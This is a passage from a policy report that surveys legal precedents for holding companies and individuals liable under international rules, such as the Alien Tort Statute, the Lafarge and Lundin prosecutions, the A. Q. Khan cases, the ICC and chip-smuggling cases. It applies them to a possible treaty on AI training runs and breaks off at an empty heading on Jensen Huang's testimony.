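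In the other claim, one of the claimants, an American citizen, sued the two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows lawsuits only against natural persons. The act covers anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. Eight justices agreed that this does not include people who merely aid torture. A person who orders torture can still be liable.

Sotomayor wrote in her dissent that the majority had overruled *Sosa* without admitting it. She pointed out that Cisco had not disputed that international law prohibits all seven alleged abuses and recognises liability for aiding them. In her view, judges should weigh foreign policy case by case, and this case posed little risk. The American government had for years condemned the persecution of Falun Gong. China was not a defendant and had not filed an objection, although it had objected to an earlier lawsuit against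 Chinese officials.

She also questioned why the majority left in place three claims from 1789 that Congress had not written into the statute either: violation of safe conducts, infringement of the rights of ambassadors, and piracy. Barrett answered that *Sosa* had merely assumed these claims existed, and that she saw no need to revisit the assumption. Barrett thus explained why the majority did not decide the point, but gave no principled reason for treating piracy differently from genocide.

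#### What the justices left undecided

The justices did not decide whether Cisco did what the claimants alleged, how much help amounts to complicity under international law, or whether knowledge is enough. The majority opinion does not discuss whether international law binds companies, so it does not settle which of the two readings of the Rome conference is correct.

David Scheffer, who had joined a brief on the claimants' side, criticised the ruling in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026). He describes the majority as denying the possibility of corporate liability, which is true in practice but imprecise, because the ruling also protects individuals. In *Jesner*, Kennedy had reassured victims that they could still sue the responsible employees under the statute. After *Cisco*, they can do so only if the claim is one of the three from 1789.

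The effect on companies is nevertheless greater. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) notes that nearly all claims against companies under the statute alleged aiding and abetting. Cope (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Deals Final Blow to Corporate Human Rights Accountability*, concludes that claimants can no longer use the statute against technology companies that assist abuses unless Congress passes a new law. Her organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, filed briefs in the case. Scheffer sees some remaining opportunities in state courts and abroad. Specific federal statutes, such as the one on human trafficking, still apply to companies.

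An American developer that sold a foreign police force an AI model for finding dissidents would therefore be very unlikely to face a federal lawsuit based on international law alone. If governments wanted victims of a treaty breach to be able to sue in the United States, they would need Congress to create that right expressly.

### How many claimants received money

Even before *Cisco*, claimants seldom collected anything. Ewell, Hathaway and Nohle built a database of every case under the statute with a published opinion from 1789 to June 2021, and they give the main figures in *Has the Alien Tort Statute Made a Difference?* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2022).

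| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Separate cases | 300 |
| Judgments for the claimant | 52 |
| Money judgments that no court later overturned | 25 |
| Money judgments that claimants appear to have collected, all only in part | 6 |
| Settlements before a judgment on the merits | 33 |

Sotomayor's dissent cites the same research to say that 52 cases "succeeded". Fifty-two is the number of favourable judgments, fewer than half of which produced a lasting award of money. About one case in twelve ended with such an award, and one in fifty with any known payment under it.

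Most of the winning claims were not against companies. An older catalogue, View from LL2's *alien tort statute cases resulting in plaintiff victories* (2009), found only two judgments against companies by then, one by default and one after a jury trial. Settlements were more common, and over half of the 33 in the database were in cases against companies. In 2009, for example, Shell paid 15.5 million dollars to settle claims, which it denied, that it had been complicit in the execution of the Nigerian activist Ken Saro-Wiwa and others. The true number of settlements may be higher, because some are confidential and some cases end without a published opinion.

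Former participants told the researchers that they valued the chance to expose wrongdoing and be heard in court. Those are real benefits, but a company deciding whether to accept a contract is more likely to consider the cost of a settlement and damage to its reputation. The researchers' full article, *Has the Alien Tort Statute Made a Difference?*, concludes that existing tools have not dealt adequately with companies' contributions to abuses and recommends considering legislation aimed at them.

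### Criminal cases against companies and their managers

Criminal courts have convicted companies in a few cases, usually together with managers. Some of the charges were not for complicity in an atrocity.

| Case | Company | People | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Jadeed, Special Tribunal for Lebanon | Charged with contempt | Karma Khayat, a senior news executive, charged with contempt | Company acquitted in 2015; Khayat fined 10,000 euros, then acquitted on appeal in 2016 |
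| Akhbar Beirut, Special Tribunal for Lebanon | Charged with contempt | Ibrahim Al Amin, editor-in-chief, charged with contempt | Both convicted in 2016; fines of 6,000 euros for the company and 20,000 for Al Amin |
| Lafarge, United States | Charged with conspiring to support terrorist groups | None charged in that case | Guilty plea in 2022; about 778 million dollars in fines and forfeiture |
| Lafarge, France | Charged with financing terrorism and breaching sanctions | Former executives and others charged | Company and eight people convicted in April 2026; appeals filed |
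| Lundin, Sweden | Faces a fine and forfeiture | Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter charged with complicity in war crimes | Judgment due in February 2027 |

#### The Special Tribunal for Lebanon

The United Nations and Lebanon set up the Special Tribunal for Lebanon to try those responsible for the 2005 assassination of the former prime minister Rafik Hariri. Al Jadeed, a television company, and Akhbar Beirut, a newspaper publisher, released information about people they presented as confidential witnesses. The tribunal's rules allowed it to punish any "person" who knowingly interfered with its work. A single judge ruled that this did not include companies, but in October 2014 an appeals panel overruled him by a majority, citing Lebanese law and a growing international acceptance of corporate liability. The tribunal later convicted Akhbar Beirut, the first time an international tribunal had convicted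 a company.

The cases are a narrow precedent because they concerned contempt, an offence against a court's own proceedings, and every court needs some power to protect its witnesses. The tribunal had no jurisdiction over companies for the assassination itself, so it could not have tried a firm for supplying the explosives. The fines were also too small to affect a large business.

The judges followed Lebanese law and would convict a company only on proof that a particular person had committed the offence while holding a suitable position or authority in it. Al Jadeed was acquitted at trial because the prosecution had not proved that Khayat had this authority. The Rome working paper of July 1998 would have created the same difficulty.

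#### The Malabo Protocol

The African Union adopted a broader model at a summit in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in June 2014. The Malabo Protocol would give a regional court a criminal chamber with jurisdiction over companies as well as people, but not over states. The chamber could try fourteen crimes, including genocide, war crimes, corruption, money laundering and the illegal exploitation of natural resources.

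Article 46C lets prosecutors prove a company's state of mind without first convicting a manager. They can prove intention by showing that the act was company policy, and judges may infer a policy if it is the most reasonable explanation of what the company did. A company can count as knowing something even if the information is divided among its staff. For example, if one team at an AI developer knows how much computing a customer has bought, and another knows that the customer is planning a banned training run, the court could combine what the two teams know.

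The protocol has had no practical effect. It needs fifteen ratifications, and ten years after its adoption it had far fewer. The corporate clause is probably not the only reason, since governments would also have to pay for the enlarged court. Human rights groups have strongly criticized another article, which protects serving heads of state and other senior officials from prosecution. Under the protocol, the court could try a company for helping a president commit a crime while the president remained immune in office.

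#### Lafarge

The French cement company Lafarge kept a factory running in northern Syria during the civil war by paying armed groups, including the Islamic State group. ICTJ's *French Cement-Maker Lafarge Found Guilty of Financing Jihadists in Syria* (2026) reports that a Paris court found payments of nearly 5.6 million euros through a Syrian subsidiary in 2013 and 2014. Using a subsidiary did not protect the parent company or its executives. According to *War and business* (2026), the judges found that Bruno Lafont, the chairman and chief executive, had approved the principle of doing business with terrorist entities.

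The court sentenced Lafont to six years in prison, starting immediately, and fined him 225,000 euros. Christian Herrault, a former deputy managing director, received five years. Kiefer and Lavite (2026), in *An unprecedented verdict*, count eight convicted individuals, four of them former top executives, while Schumacher (2026), in *France*, counts nine, Lafont and eight other former employees.

Lafarge received the maximum fine for financing terrorism, 1.125 million euros. French law caps a company's fine at five times the maximum for a person, which kept the fine to a fifth of what Lafarge had paid the armed groups. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France* (2026) reports a further customs fine of 4.57 million euros, which the company must pay jointly with four former executives. It also reports that Lafarge and eight co-defendants, including Lafont, have appealed, so the convictions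 are not final.

The American penalty of 2022 was roughly 600 times the French fine for financing terrorism, although it punished much of the same conduct. American prosecutors obtained the penalty through a guilty plea and charged no executives in that case. The French court imprisoned executives, but the fine it could impose was too small to have much effect on the company's finances. Drafters who want to penalise both a firm and its managers would have to check that each national law allows a large enough maximum fine. A cap of about a million euros would be trivial for a company that spends billions on computing, whereas one set as a percentage of turnover, as in the EU's AI Act, would grow with the company.

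Neither conviction was for complicity in the armed groups' atrocities. A separate French investigation concerns complicity in crimes against humanity. In a 2021 ruling in that case, France's highest criminal court held that an accomplice does not have to share the perpetrators' aims, and that it is enough to help them while knowing that they are committing or will commit such crimes. It added that knowingly paying millions to an organisation with purely criminal aims can amount to complicity, even if the company's only motive is to continue its business. A French court would therefore be more likely than one that required purpose to convict a technology supplier that cared only about revenue.

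#### Lundin

The Swedish prosecution concerns the same war in Sudan as the failed American lawsuit against Talisman. Ian Lundin was chairman of Lundin Oil, and Alex Schneiter was an executive who later became its chief executive. Prosecutors accuse them of complicity in war crimes between 1999 and 2003. According to ThePrint's account of the indictment, the company asked Sudan's government to secure a potential oilfield, knowing this would mean seizing the area by force. The army and allied militias then attacked civilians. Both men deny the accusations.

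The trial opened in September 2023 and took more than 300 days in court, according to *Prison sentences sought for the two Lundin executives*. The prosecution asked for ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter, according to Arab News' *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs* (2026). It also sought ten-year business bans for both men, according to TRT World's *Two oil executives go on trial in Sweden for 'war crimes'* (2023).

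Under Swedish law, a company cannot commit a crime, but a court can fine it and confiscate its profits when someone commits a crime in its business. Prosecutors are seeking both from Orrön Energy, as the former Lundin company is now called. The Index Post puts the forfeiture claim at 2.4 billion kronor. The company sold most of its business in 2022, so it may have less to confiscate. If the court acquits both men, the claims against the company will lose their basis.

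The Stockholm District Court announced in *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026) that it had postponed its judgment from 3 December 2026 to 17 February 2027 because it needed more time to draft it. By then, more than 23 years will have passed since the last of the alleged crimes, and either side can still appeal.

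## Rules on individual scientists and engineers since the 1990s

The two Lundin defendants ran an oil company. Since the 1990s, governments have also made rules for people without that kind of authority, such as a chemist who makes nerve gas or an engineer who services a chip factory. Governments have enforced these rules mainly through their own courts and licensing offices, with very uneven results.

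### Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibits its 193 member states from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Article VII requires each state to pass penal legislation prohibiting individuals, companies and other legal entities on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids to states. The legislation must also apply to individual nationals anywhere in the world, but need not cover the state's companies or other legal entities abroad. The text of the article appears in *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), a note from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the convention.

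The Chemical Weapons Convention requires Germany to have a law under which it can prosecute a German chemist who makes sarin abroad, even in a country that has no law against it. The convention does not require Germany to have such a law for German companies operating there.

States were slow to pass these laws. By November 1998, eighteen months after the convention took effect, only 40 of the 119 members had told the OPCW what they had done, and only 18 of the laws it had reviewed covered nationals abroad. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) shows that by July 2025, 166 states had reported legislation and 132 had fully extended their penal law to nationals abroad, but 52 had reported no extension at all. These figures come from governments' own reports, and some governments have contradicted their earlier ones. Penalties are more common than rules on conduct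 abroad. OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) counted 149 states with full penalties for chemical weapons offences.

Countries have found these laws harder to update than to pass. In 2019 the members agreed to add several chemicals, including the Novichok nerve agents, to the most tightly controlled list. The change bound every member from June 2020, but five years later the OPCW could confirm for only 82 of them that it had taken effect in national law. Some national laws refer directly to the convention's list, while others copy the list and need amending whenever it changes. An AI treaty would have the same problem if its members lowered a compute threshold as training methods became more efficient. Engineers in a country that had not yet amended its statute could lawfully do what the treaty prohibited.

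### Security Council Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) imposed a similar duty on every country without requiring each one to sign a treaty. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it make decisions that bind all UN members. It decided that all states "shall adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" to stop non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

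*UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, by the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, notes that the resolution "was not easily adopted". India, Pakistan and other governments objected to a council of fifteen states legislating for all the others. A Security Council resolution on AI could likewise bind states without their individual consent, but the United States and China, the two states with the most important developers, could each veto it.

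Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity that is not acting under the lawful authority of a state. It therefore does not cover a scientist in a government weapons programme. If an AI resolution copied this definition, engineers at a private company could argue that they were exempt because they worked under a government contract.

### The prosecution of the A. Q. Khan network

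Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm in the 1970s and took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for reactors and bombs. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of attempted espionage, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not properly received the summons. He later ran a smuggling network that supplied the nuclear programmes of Libya, Iran and North Korea until it was exposed in 2003 and 2004. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, put the number of key people in the network at 50 or more, and most of them never faced a court.

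| Person | Role | Country | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan | Head of the network | Pakistan | Confessed in 2004; pardon and several years of house arrest |
| B. S. A. Tahir | Khan's chief middleman | Malaysia | No charge; four years' detention under a security law |
| Henk Slebos | Supplier to Pakistan | Netherlands | Convicted in 2005; one year in prison, eight months of it suspended |
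| Gerhard Wisser | Engineer | South Africa | Plea agreement in 2007; 18 years, all suspended |
| Gotthard Lerch | Engineer | Germany | Plea bargain in 2008; five and a half years, of which he served about two |
| Friedrich Tinner | Engineer | Switzerland | Plea bargain in 2012; two years, suspended |
| Urs and Marco Tinner | Friedrich's sons, who made and supplied parts | Switzerland | Plea bargain in 2012; 50 and 41 months, already served |

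The Swiss case shows how a government can obstruct a prosecution for its own reasons. The Tinners had also worked for the CIA, which recruited them to help break up the network and signed a million-dollar contract with them in June 2003. According to Albright and Rietz, American officials pressed Switzerland to treat the family favourably, and the Swiss government secretly ordered the destruction of about 900,000 computer files. Prosecutors rebuilt the case from surviving copies. The judges thought the agreed penalties too low, but accepted them because a full trial might have collapsed. Swissinfo's *Tinner family avoids jail* reports that the sons did not have to return to prison.

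Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* reports that German prosecutors could not establish that Lerch had knowingly taken part in Libya's weapons programme. Two potential witnesses, Tahir and Wisser, were in Malaysia and South Africa. Lerch did admit illegal exports. South Africa obtained guilty pleas from Wisser and his colleague Daniel Geiges, who promised to testify elsewhere, but Expatica (2008) reports that Wisser's long sentence was suspended.

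Export laws also had gaps. *3 Lessons From Switzerland's Weak Punishment of Nuclear Smugglers* (Wagner, 2025) points out that the Swiss company VAT supplied components for uranium enrichment with its government's approval, because only complete centrifuges were banned. Dutch prosecutors relied on simpler offences. Slebos had exported graphite, bearings, O-rings and other goods without a licence, according to *Key Khan network middleman convicted* (Slijper, 2005). The court convicted him, two of his companies and a former employee. The lack of a licence is much easier to prove than an intent to help build a bomb, but the sentence was correspondingly light.

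Albright and Rietz's own evidence gives limited support for their belief that the Swiss verdict will deter other smugglers. The judges traced 25.6 million Swiss francs in payments to the Tinners, who paid relatively small fines, and nobody in the network spent more than about four years in custody. Intelligence agencies and the interception of a shipment to Libya broke up the network before most of the prosecutions began.

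### The Harvard Sussex draft convention

To close some of these gaps, the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons, began drafting a treaty in 1996 that would make it an international crime for individuals to work on such weapons. Meselson and Robinson (2004) explain in *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* that existing treaties do not require a state to prosecute a foreigner on its territory for weapons offences committed elsewhere. A scientist could therefore make biological weapons in a country that tolerated the work and then travel safely to many others.

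The draft makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or use a biological or chemical weapon, or to assist or order such work. It creates no new court. A state that found a suspect on its territory would have to extradite the person or submit the case to its own prosecutors, whatever the suspect's nationality. The same rule already applies to aircraft hijackers and torturers.

The draft allows a defence for people who reasonably believed their conduct was lawful, but following a superior's orders is not a defence. It counts companies as persons where national law permits, which would have avoided much of the argument in Rome.

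The program's *Commentary to the Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* explains that there is no minimum quantity because a threshold could create a "safe harbor" for someone who deliberately stayed just below it. The drafters left it to prosecutors to ignore trivial cases. An AI treaty could hardly rely on prosecutors in this way, because universities and companies routinely train small models. It would need a threshold and a rule against splitting one large training run into smaller ones.

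#### Why states did not adopt it

The Netherlands presented the draft to a European Union working group in January 2002, and Britain said later that year that it was ready to see the idea taken forward. By about 2008, according to the *Commentary*, these were still the only two states that had publicly taken note of it. No group of governments took it through the UN General Assembly, so there is no debate or vote to show why it failed, and the likely reasons have to be inferred from its contents and from what governments did instead.

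The draft would have exposed officials and government scientists to arrest abroad. Defensive research can use the same agents as a weapons programme, so a state might worry that a hostile government would prosecute its staff. The draft protects work that the existing conventions permit, but a foreign court would decide whether a project qualified.

Governments also had alternatives that left them more control. In November 2001 President George W. Bush called for strict national laws against biological weapons, with strong extradition rules. OPCW's *CBW Criminalisation and Universal Jurisdiction* (2001), an article promoting the draft, warned of efforts to limit international criminal law to the use of biological weapons with "lethal intent". Resolution 1540 then required national laws against non-state actors. The *Commentary* argues that the resolution is no substitute, because it contains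 nothing on extradition and does not cover people acting for a state. The second omission was probably an advantage for many governments.

### The American rule on advanced Chinese chip plants

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued export controls intended to deny China expertise as well as machines. They required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at plants in China. This included shipping or servicing equipment for such plants, even if the equipment was entirely foreign. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone located in the United States, and American companies. A wilful breach of the export control law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

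The rule's restrictions on people took effect on 12 October, five days after publication. That day the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule. The American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory, a leading Chinese chipmaker. The Wall Street Journal found at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. They had to get a licence, change what they did, leave their jobs or give up their citizenship.

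The rule changed behaviour within days, without a trial, because employers did most of the enforcement. A multinational company cannot easily risk its access to American technology for one maintenance contract. The government only had to define the work that needed a licence, as the Dutch export laws had done for Slebos's O-rings, and did not have to prove any intention to build a weapon.

Some of the rule's effect was excessive or temporary. The Commerce Department had to explain that the rule did not cover routine clerical work. In October 2023 it exempted individuals working for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, subject to conditions on ownership. The rule then fell mainly on Americans employed by Chinese firms, who could escape it by changing nationality. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, was an American citizen in 2022, but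 by 2025 the company listed him as Chinese. The rule also could not stop Chinese engineers from using what they had already learned.

### He Jiankui

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the gene CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned the experiment because the long-term risks were unknown and there were safer ways to protect the children from infection. A third gene-edited child was born in 2019.

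Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited implanting genetically modified human embryos, but they carried no criminal penalties. Prosecutors therefore charged He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about 430,000 dollars. It also sentenced two colleagues, Zhang Renli to two years in prison and Qin Jinzhou to a suspended term of 18 months. The court found that the three had forged ethics documents and had arranged for doctors who did not know about the gene editing to implant the embryos, and it convicted none of those doctors.

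The whole process took thirteen months, far less than any of the main Khan cases. The suspects and most of the evidence were in one country, He Jiankui had described the experiment himself, and the government wanted a conviction after the international criticism. The case is much weaker evidence of how China would treat a scientist who broke an international rule while working on a project the government supported.

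China amended its criminal code in 2021 to punish implanting gene-edited embryos with up to seven years in prison. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and returned to research, saying he would work on treatments for genetic diseases.

### The record of the International Criminal Court

An AI treaty could instead give an international court power over individuals, so that enforcement would not depend on one government. The International Criminal Court, which opened in 2002, is the best test of how this might work.

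| Measure | Position at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Member states | 125 |
| Major states outside | United States, China, Russia and India |
| People convicted of atrocities, excluding convictions overturned on appeal | 9 |
| Suspects publicly wanted and still at large | About 30 |
| Court officials under US sanctions | 11: eight judges and three prosecutors |

Hungary had also given notice that it would leave in June 2026, and Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had announced their withdrawal.

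All nine convicted people belonged to armed groups in African conflicts, and none was a company executive or a weapons engineer. The low number partly reflects the size of the cases, which can involve thousands of victims and witnesses in a war zone. A trial about one training run should be simpler if the court could obtain the company's records.

The International Criminal Court depends on governments to make arrests. Mongolia, a member, received the Russian president Vladimir Putin in September 2024 despite the court's warrant for him, and Hungary did the same for the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu in April 2025. But in March 2025 the Philippines arrested its own former president, Rodrigo Duterte, and sent him to The Hague, although it had left the court six years earlier. The difference was that the government in Manila had become his political opponent. An engineer would usually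 have less protection than a head of government, and even an unexecuted warrant would make it risky to visit the court's 125 member countries.

The International Criminal Court can try citizens of non-member states for crimes committed on a member's territory. If it had jurisdiction over prohibited training runs, it could therefore try an American engineer for work done in London, but not for work done in San Francisco. The Security Council can refer situations in non-member states to the court, but the United States and China could veto a referral.

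The American sanctions followed the court's investigations of American and Israeli personnel. An order President Trump signed in February 2025 lets the government freeze court officials' assets in the United States, bar them from the country, and forbid Americans to provide them with services. An AI court would be especially vulnerable to such measures, because it would probably need help from American cloud companies, chipmakers and technical experts to investigate a case.

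### The problem of many hands

Even a court that could arrest anyone would have to decide whom to charge. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands": when many people contribute to a decision or policy, it is hard to identify anyone responsible for the result. Google's 2025 technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 authors. Most contributed a small part of the work, and many could have left without delaying it much.

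A person's responsibility depends on what they contributed, what they knew, and whether they could have stopped the work. An engineer who contributed to a training run that exceeded a legal threshold may not have known that it did, or may not have had the power to stop it.

| Role | Contribution | Likely knowledge | Power to stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Prepares text that several models use | May not know which run will use it | Can refuse, but a colleague can take over |
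| Data centre engineer | Keeps the chips working | Knows how many chips are running, but perhaps not for what | Can interrupt the run briefly |
| Research lead | Designs the run | Knows or can calculate the total computation | Can shrink or cancel it |
| Chief executive | Approves the budget | Depends on what staff report | Can cancel it |

The data centre engineer resembles the technician acquitted in the Zyklon B case, but might have more direct control over the forbidden act than the technician did. Punishing everyone in the table equally would be unfair to the data engineer. If a law required full knowledge and full control, however, it might cover only the research lead, and it would not cover the lead either if the company divided that job among several people.

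A 2026 comment published by the ICC Forum, *Criminalizing Ecocide*, examines the same problem for executives whose companies destroy the environment. The International Criminal Court can convict a leader who commits a crime through an organisation whose members carry out orders almost automatically. The comment argues that companies rarely work this way, because their leaders delegate decisions instead of ordering each act. It also warns that executives could divide information among themselves so that none of them knew enough to be guilty, and that a junior employee could become the scapegoat.

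Superior responsibility might not solve this. In 2018 the court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. They held that commanders are not at fault for not taking steps beyond their power, and that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of commanding troops in another country. According to the ICC Forum comment, executives far from a company's operations would probably benefit from similar reasoning. Distance is less of an obstacle for AI, since the head of a laboratory may work in the same building as the research team and can cancel a run remotely.

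Staff can have much more power together than alone. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. They were defending their leader, but a similar threat by staff who refused to build something dangerous could stop a training run. Criminal liability might encourage engineers to refuse, because each could say that the law left no choice, but it might also make those who had already taken part hide what they knew.

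Treaty drafters can make it easier to identify who is responsible for a violation by assigning responsibility in advance. Since 2016, British banks have had to give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. An AI treaty could require each frontier developer to name one person who must approve every large training run and certify its total computation. Prosecutors would then know whom to investigate, and most engineers would have little reason to fear prosecution for routine work. But the named person would need real authority to cancel a run, or the company could appoint someone just to take the blame.

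## How companies move out of a treaty's reach

A rule that holds one named manager responsible for a training run works only if a member state can reach the company. Companies can change where they are registered, who appears to own them and where they do their computing, usually much faster than governments can amend a treaty.

### Five methods of evasion

A company can set up a subsidiary in a state that has not joined the treaty. The law treats a subsidiary as a separate legal person, so a statute that covers companies incorporated in the home state does not automatically cover the subsidiary. A frontier developer could send its code to the subsidiary and run the prohibited training there. The home state could still punish what the parent did at home, such as sending the code, but only if the statute covered that conduct.

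The company can also move its own registration to another state. That state may even be a party to the treaty, as long as it enforces the rules weakly.

A shell buyer is a company with little business of its own that buys restricted goods and passes them to the real customer. The seller compares the shell's name with a list of banned customers and finds no match.

A corporate group can put its riskiest work in a thinly funded subsidiary and dissolve it if a court fines it. Sweden raised this problem in 1998 at the Rome conference that created the International Criminal Court. A court could collect little of a billion-dollar fine from a company that rents its computers and has no savings.

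Finally, a company can rent computing capacity abroad. Its staff send code and data over the internet, so it does not need to ship anything to the other country or own anything there. The owner of the data centre may not know what the customer is training.

### Sponsors "of convenience" in seabed mining

The rules on deep-seabed mining anticipated some of these moves. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), which has about 170 parties, gives the International Seabed Authority control over minerals on the ocean floor outside national jurisdiction. A private company that wants to explore or mine there needs a contract with the Authority and the sponsorship of a member state. The contract binds the company directly, and the Authority can fine it or end the contract for serious violations.

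A company must have the nationality of its sponsoring state or be effectively controlled by that state or its nationals. If it has the nationality of one state but is controlled from another, both states must sponsor it. In practice, the Authority has looked at where a company is registered, not who ultimately owns it, so a foreign group can qualify through a local subsidiary. The Metals Company, a Canadian business, has a subsidiary in Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, and that subsidiary signed an exploration contract in 2011.

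Nauru worried about what it might have to pay if a company it sponsored caused damage. At its suggestion, the Authority asked for an advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The judges replied in February 2011 that a sponsoring state owes due diligence. The state must adopt laws and administrative measures to make the company comply, and it is liable only if it fails to do so and the failure causes damage.

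The judges also held that these duties are generally the same for rich and poor sponsoring states. Otherwise, companies from rich countries might set up in poorer ones to get lighter rules. The judges warned that the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience" would jeopardise uniform protection of the marine environment.

Under the opinion, a small state cannot offer a lower legal standard, but it may still lack the inspectors to enforce the higher one. Victims also go uncompensated if the sponsor has been diligent and the company has no money. The judges acknowledged this gap and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund.

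### The Metals Company's American application

The United States has never joined the Convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, and five days later The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied to mine in international waters under a 1980 US law. The application covered seabed that the group had explored under its contracts with the Authority. The Authority's secretary-general objected that no state could authorise such mining on its own.

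The application has moved forward but has not yet produced a permit. In 2026 the company combined its requests for an exploration licence and a mining permit, and the American agency in charge, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), published them in August, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026). NOAA then certified the exploration request. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that the agency had withheld documents the public was entitled to see, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expected NOAA's decision by mid-December.

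Other companies are using the same route. Deep Sea Minerals Corp., a second applicant, said in June that NOAA had found its application in "substantial compliance" with the rules (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*).

The Convention's members still have some power over The Metals Company. Its parent company is in Canada and the contractor that runs its mining ship is in Switzerland, and both countries are parties. Members also must not recognise claims to minerals taken outside the Convention's rules, which could make the metal harder to sell. But the company still applied to the United States. The Authority's contracts were valuable while they were the only legal way to reach the minerals, and the United States has offered another. If an international body licensed large training runs, a major state outside the treaty could undercut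 it in the same way by issuing its own licences.

### Ship registration

A ship on the high seas is mainly subject to the law of the state whose flag it flies, and each state decides which ships to register. The Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between the ship and the state. But the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in 1999 that a weak link does not entitle other states to treat a registration as invalid. A 1986 UN convention would have required national owners or crews, but too few states joined for it to take effect.

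Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register about 45% of the world's shipping capacity, while owners in Greece, China and Japan control about 40%. More than 70% of capacity is registered outside the owner's country. Owners can register ships in Liberia without dealing with officials there, because a private company in Virginia runs the Liberian register.

Some owners change flags for a single voyage. Since the end of 2018, EU law has required large ships with EU flags to be scrapped at approved yards. An owner can avoid this by selling an old ship to a dealer, who registers it somewhere like the Comoros before sending it to a beach in South Asia.

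Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands belong to the main treaties on safety and pollution, so registering a ship there does not take it outside those treaties. These states may enforce the rules less strictly, but port inspections partly make up for that. Since 1982, European maritime authorities have coordinated inspections of foreign ships and detained dangerous ones, and they treat ships from states outside the treaties no more favorably. As with oil-spill insurance, owners comply because they need access to the ports. An AI developer can reach its customers online, but it still needs to collect their payments, and member states could allow this only if the developer complies.

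### Shell companies and AI chips

Computer chips look easier to control than companies, because they are physical goods and few firms can make the best ones. The United States requires a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Intermediaries have got around this requirement in recent smuggling cases.

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company in California. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), prosecutors accuse Lui of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to get more than $300 million worth of servers to China.

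A larger case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announces charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen. Prosecutors allege that Shao's companies ordered servers as a front for Megaspeed and for customers in China, some with military ties. The other defendants are the co-founder of a major American server manufacturer, who is awaiting trial, and one of its sales managers. Shao and the sales manager are fugitives. MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* reports that a consultant to the manufacturer Supermicro has admitted taking part in a scheme worth billions of dollars.

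Megaspeed's structure shows why checking a customer's name isn't enough. It began in 2015 under the name 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its accounts for 2024 list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to Cheong and Liang's *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry is checking whether one of them, SpeedMatrix, re-exported chips, AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports. The United States has since barred Megaspeed from buying advanced chips, and the company says it is investigating whether it complied with the controls, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026).

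#### Jensen Huang's testimony

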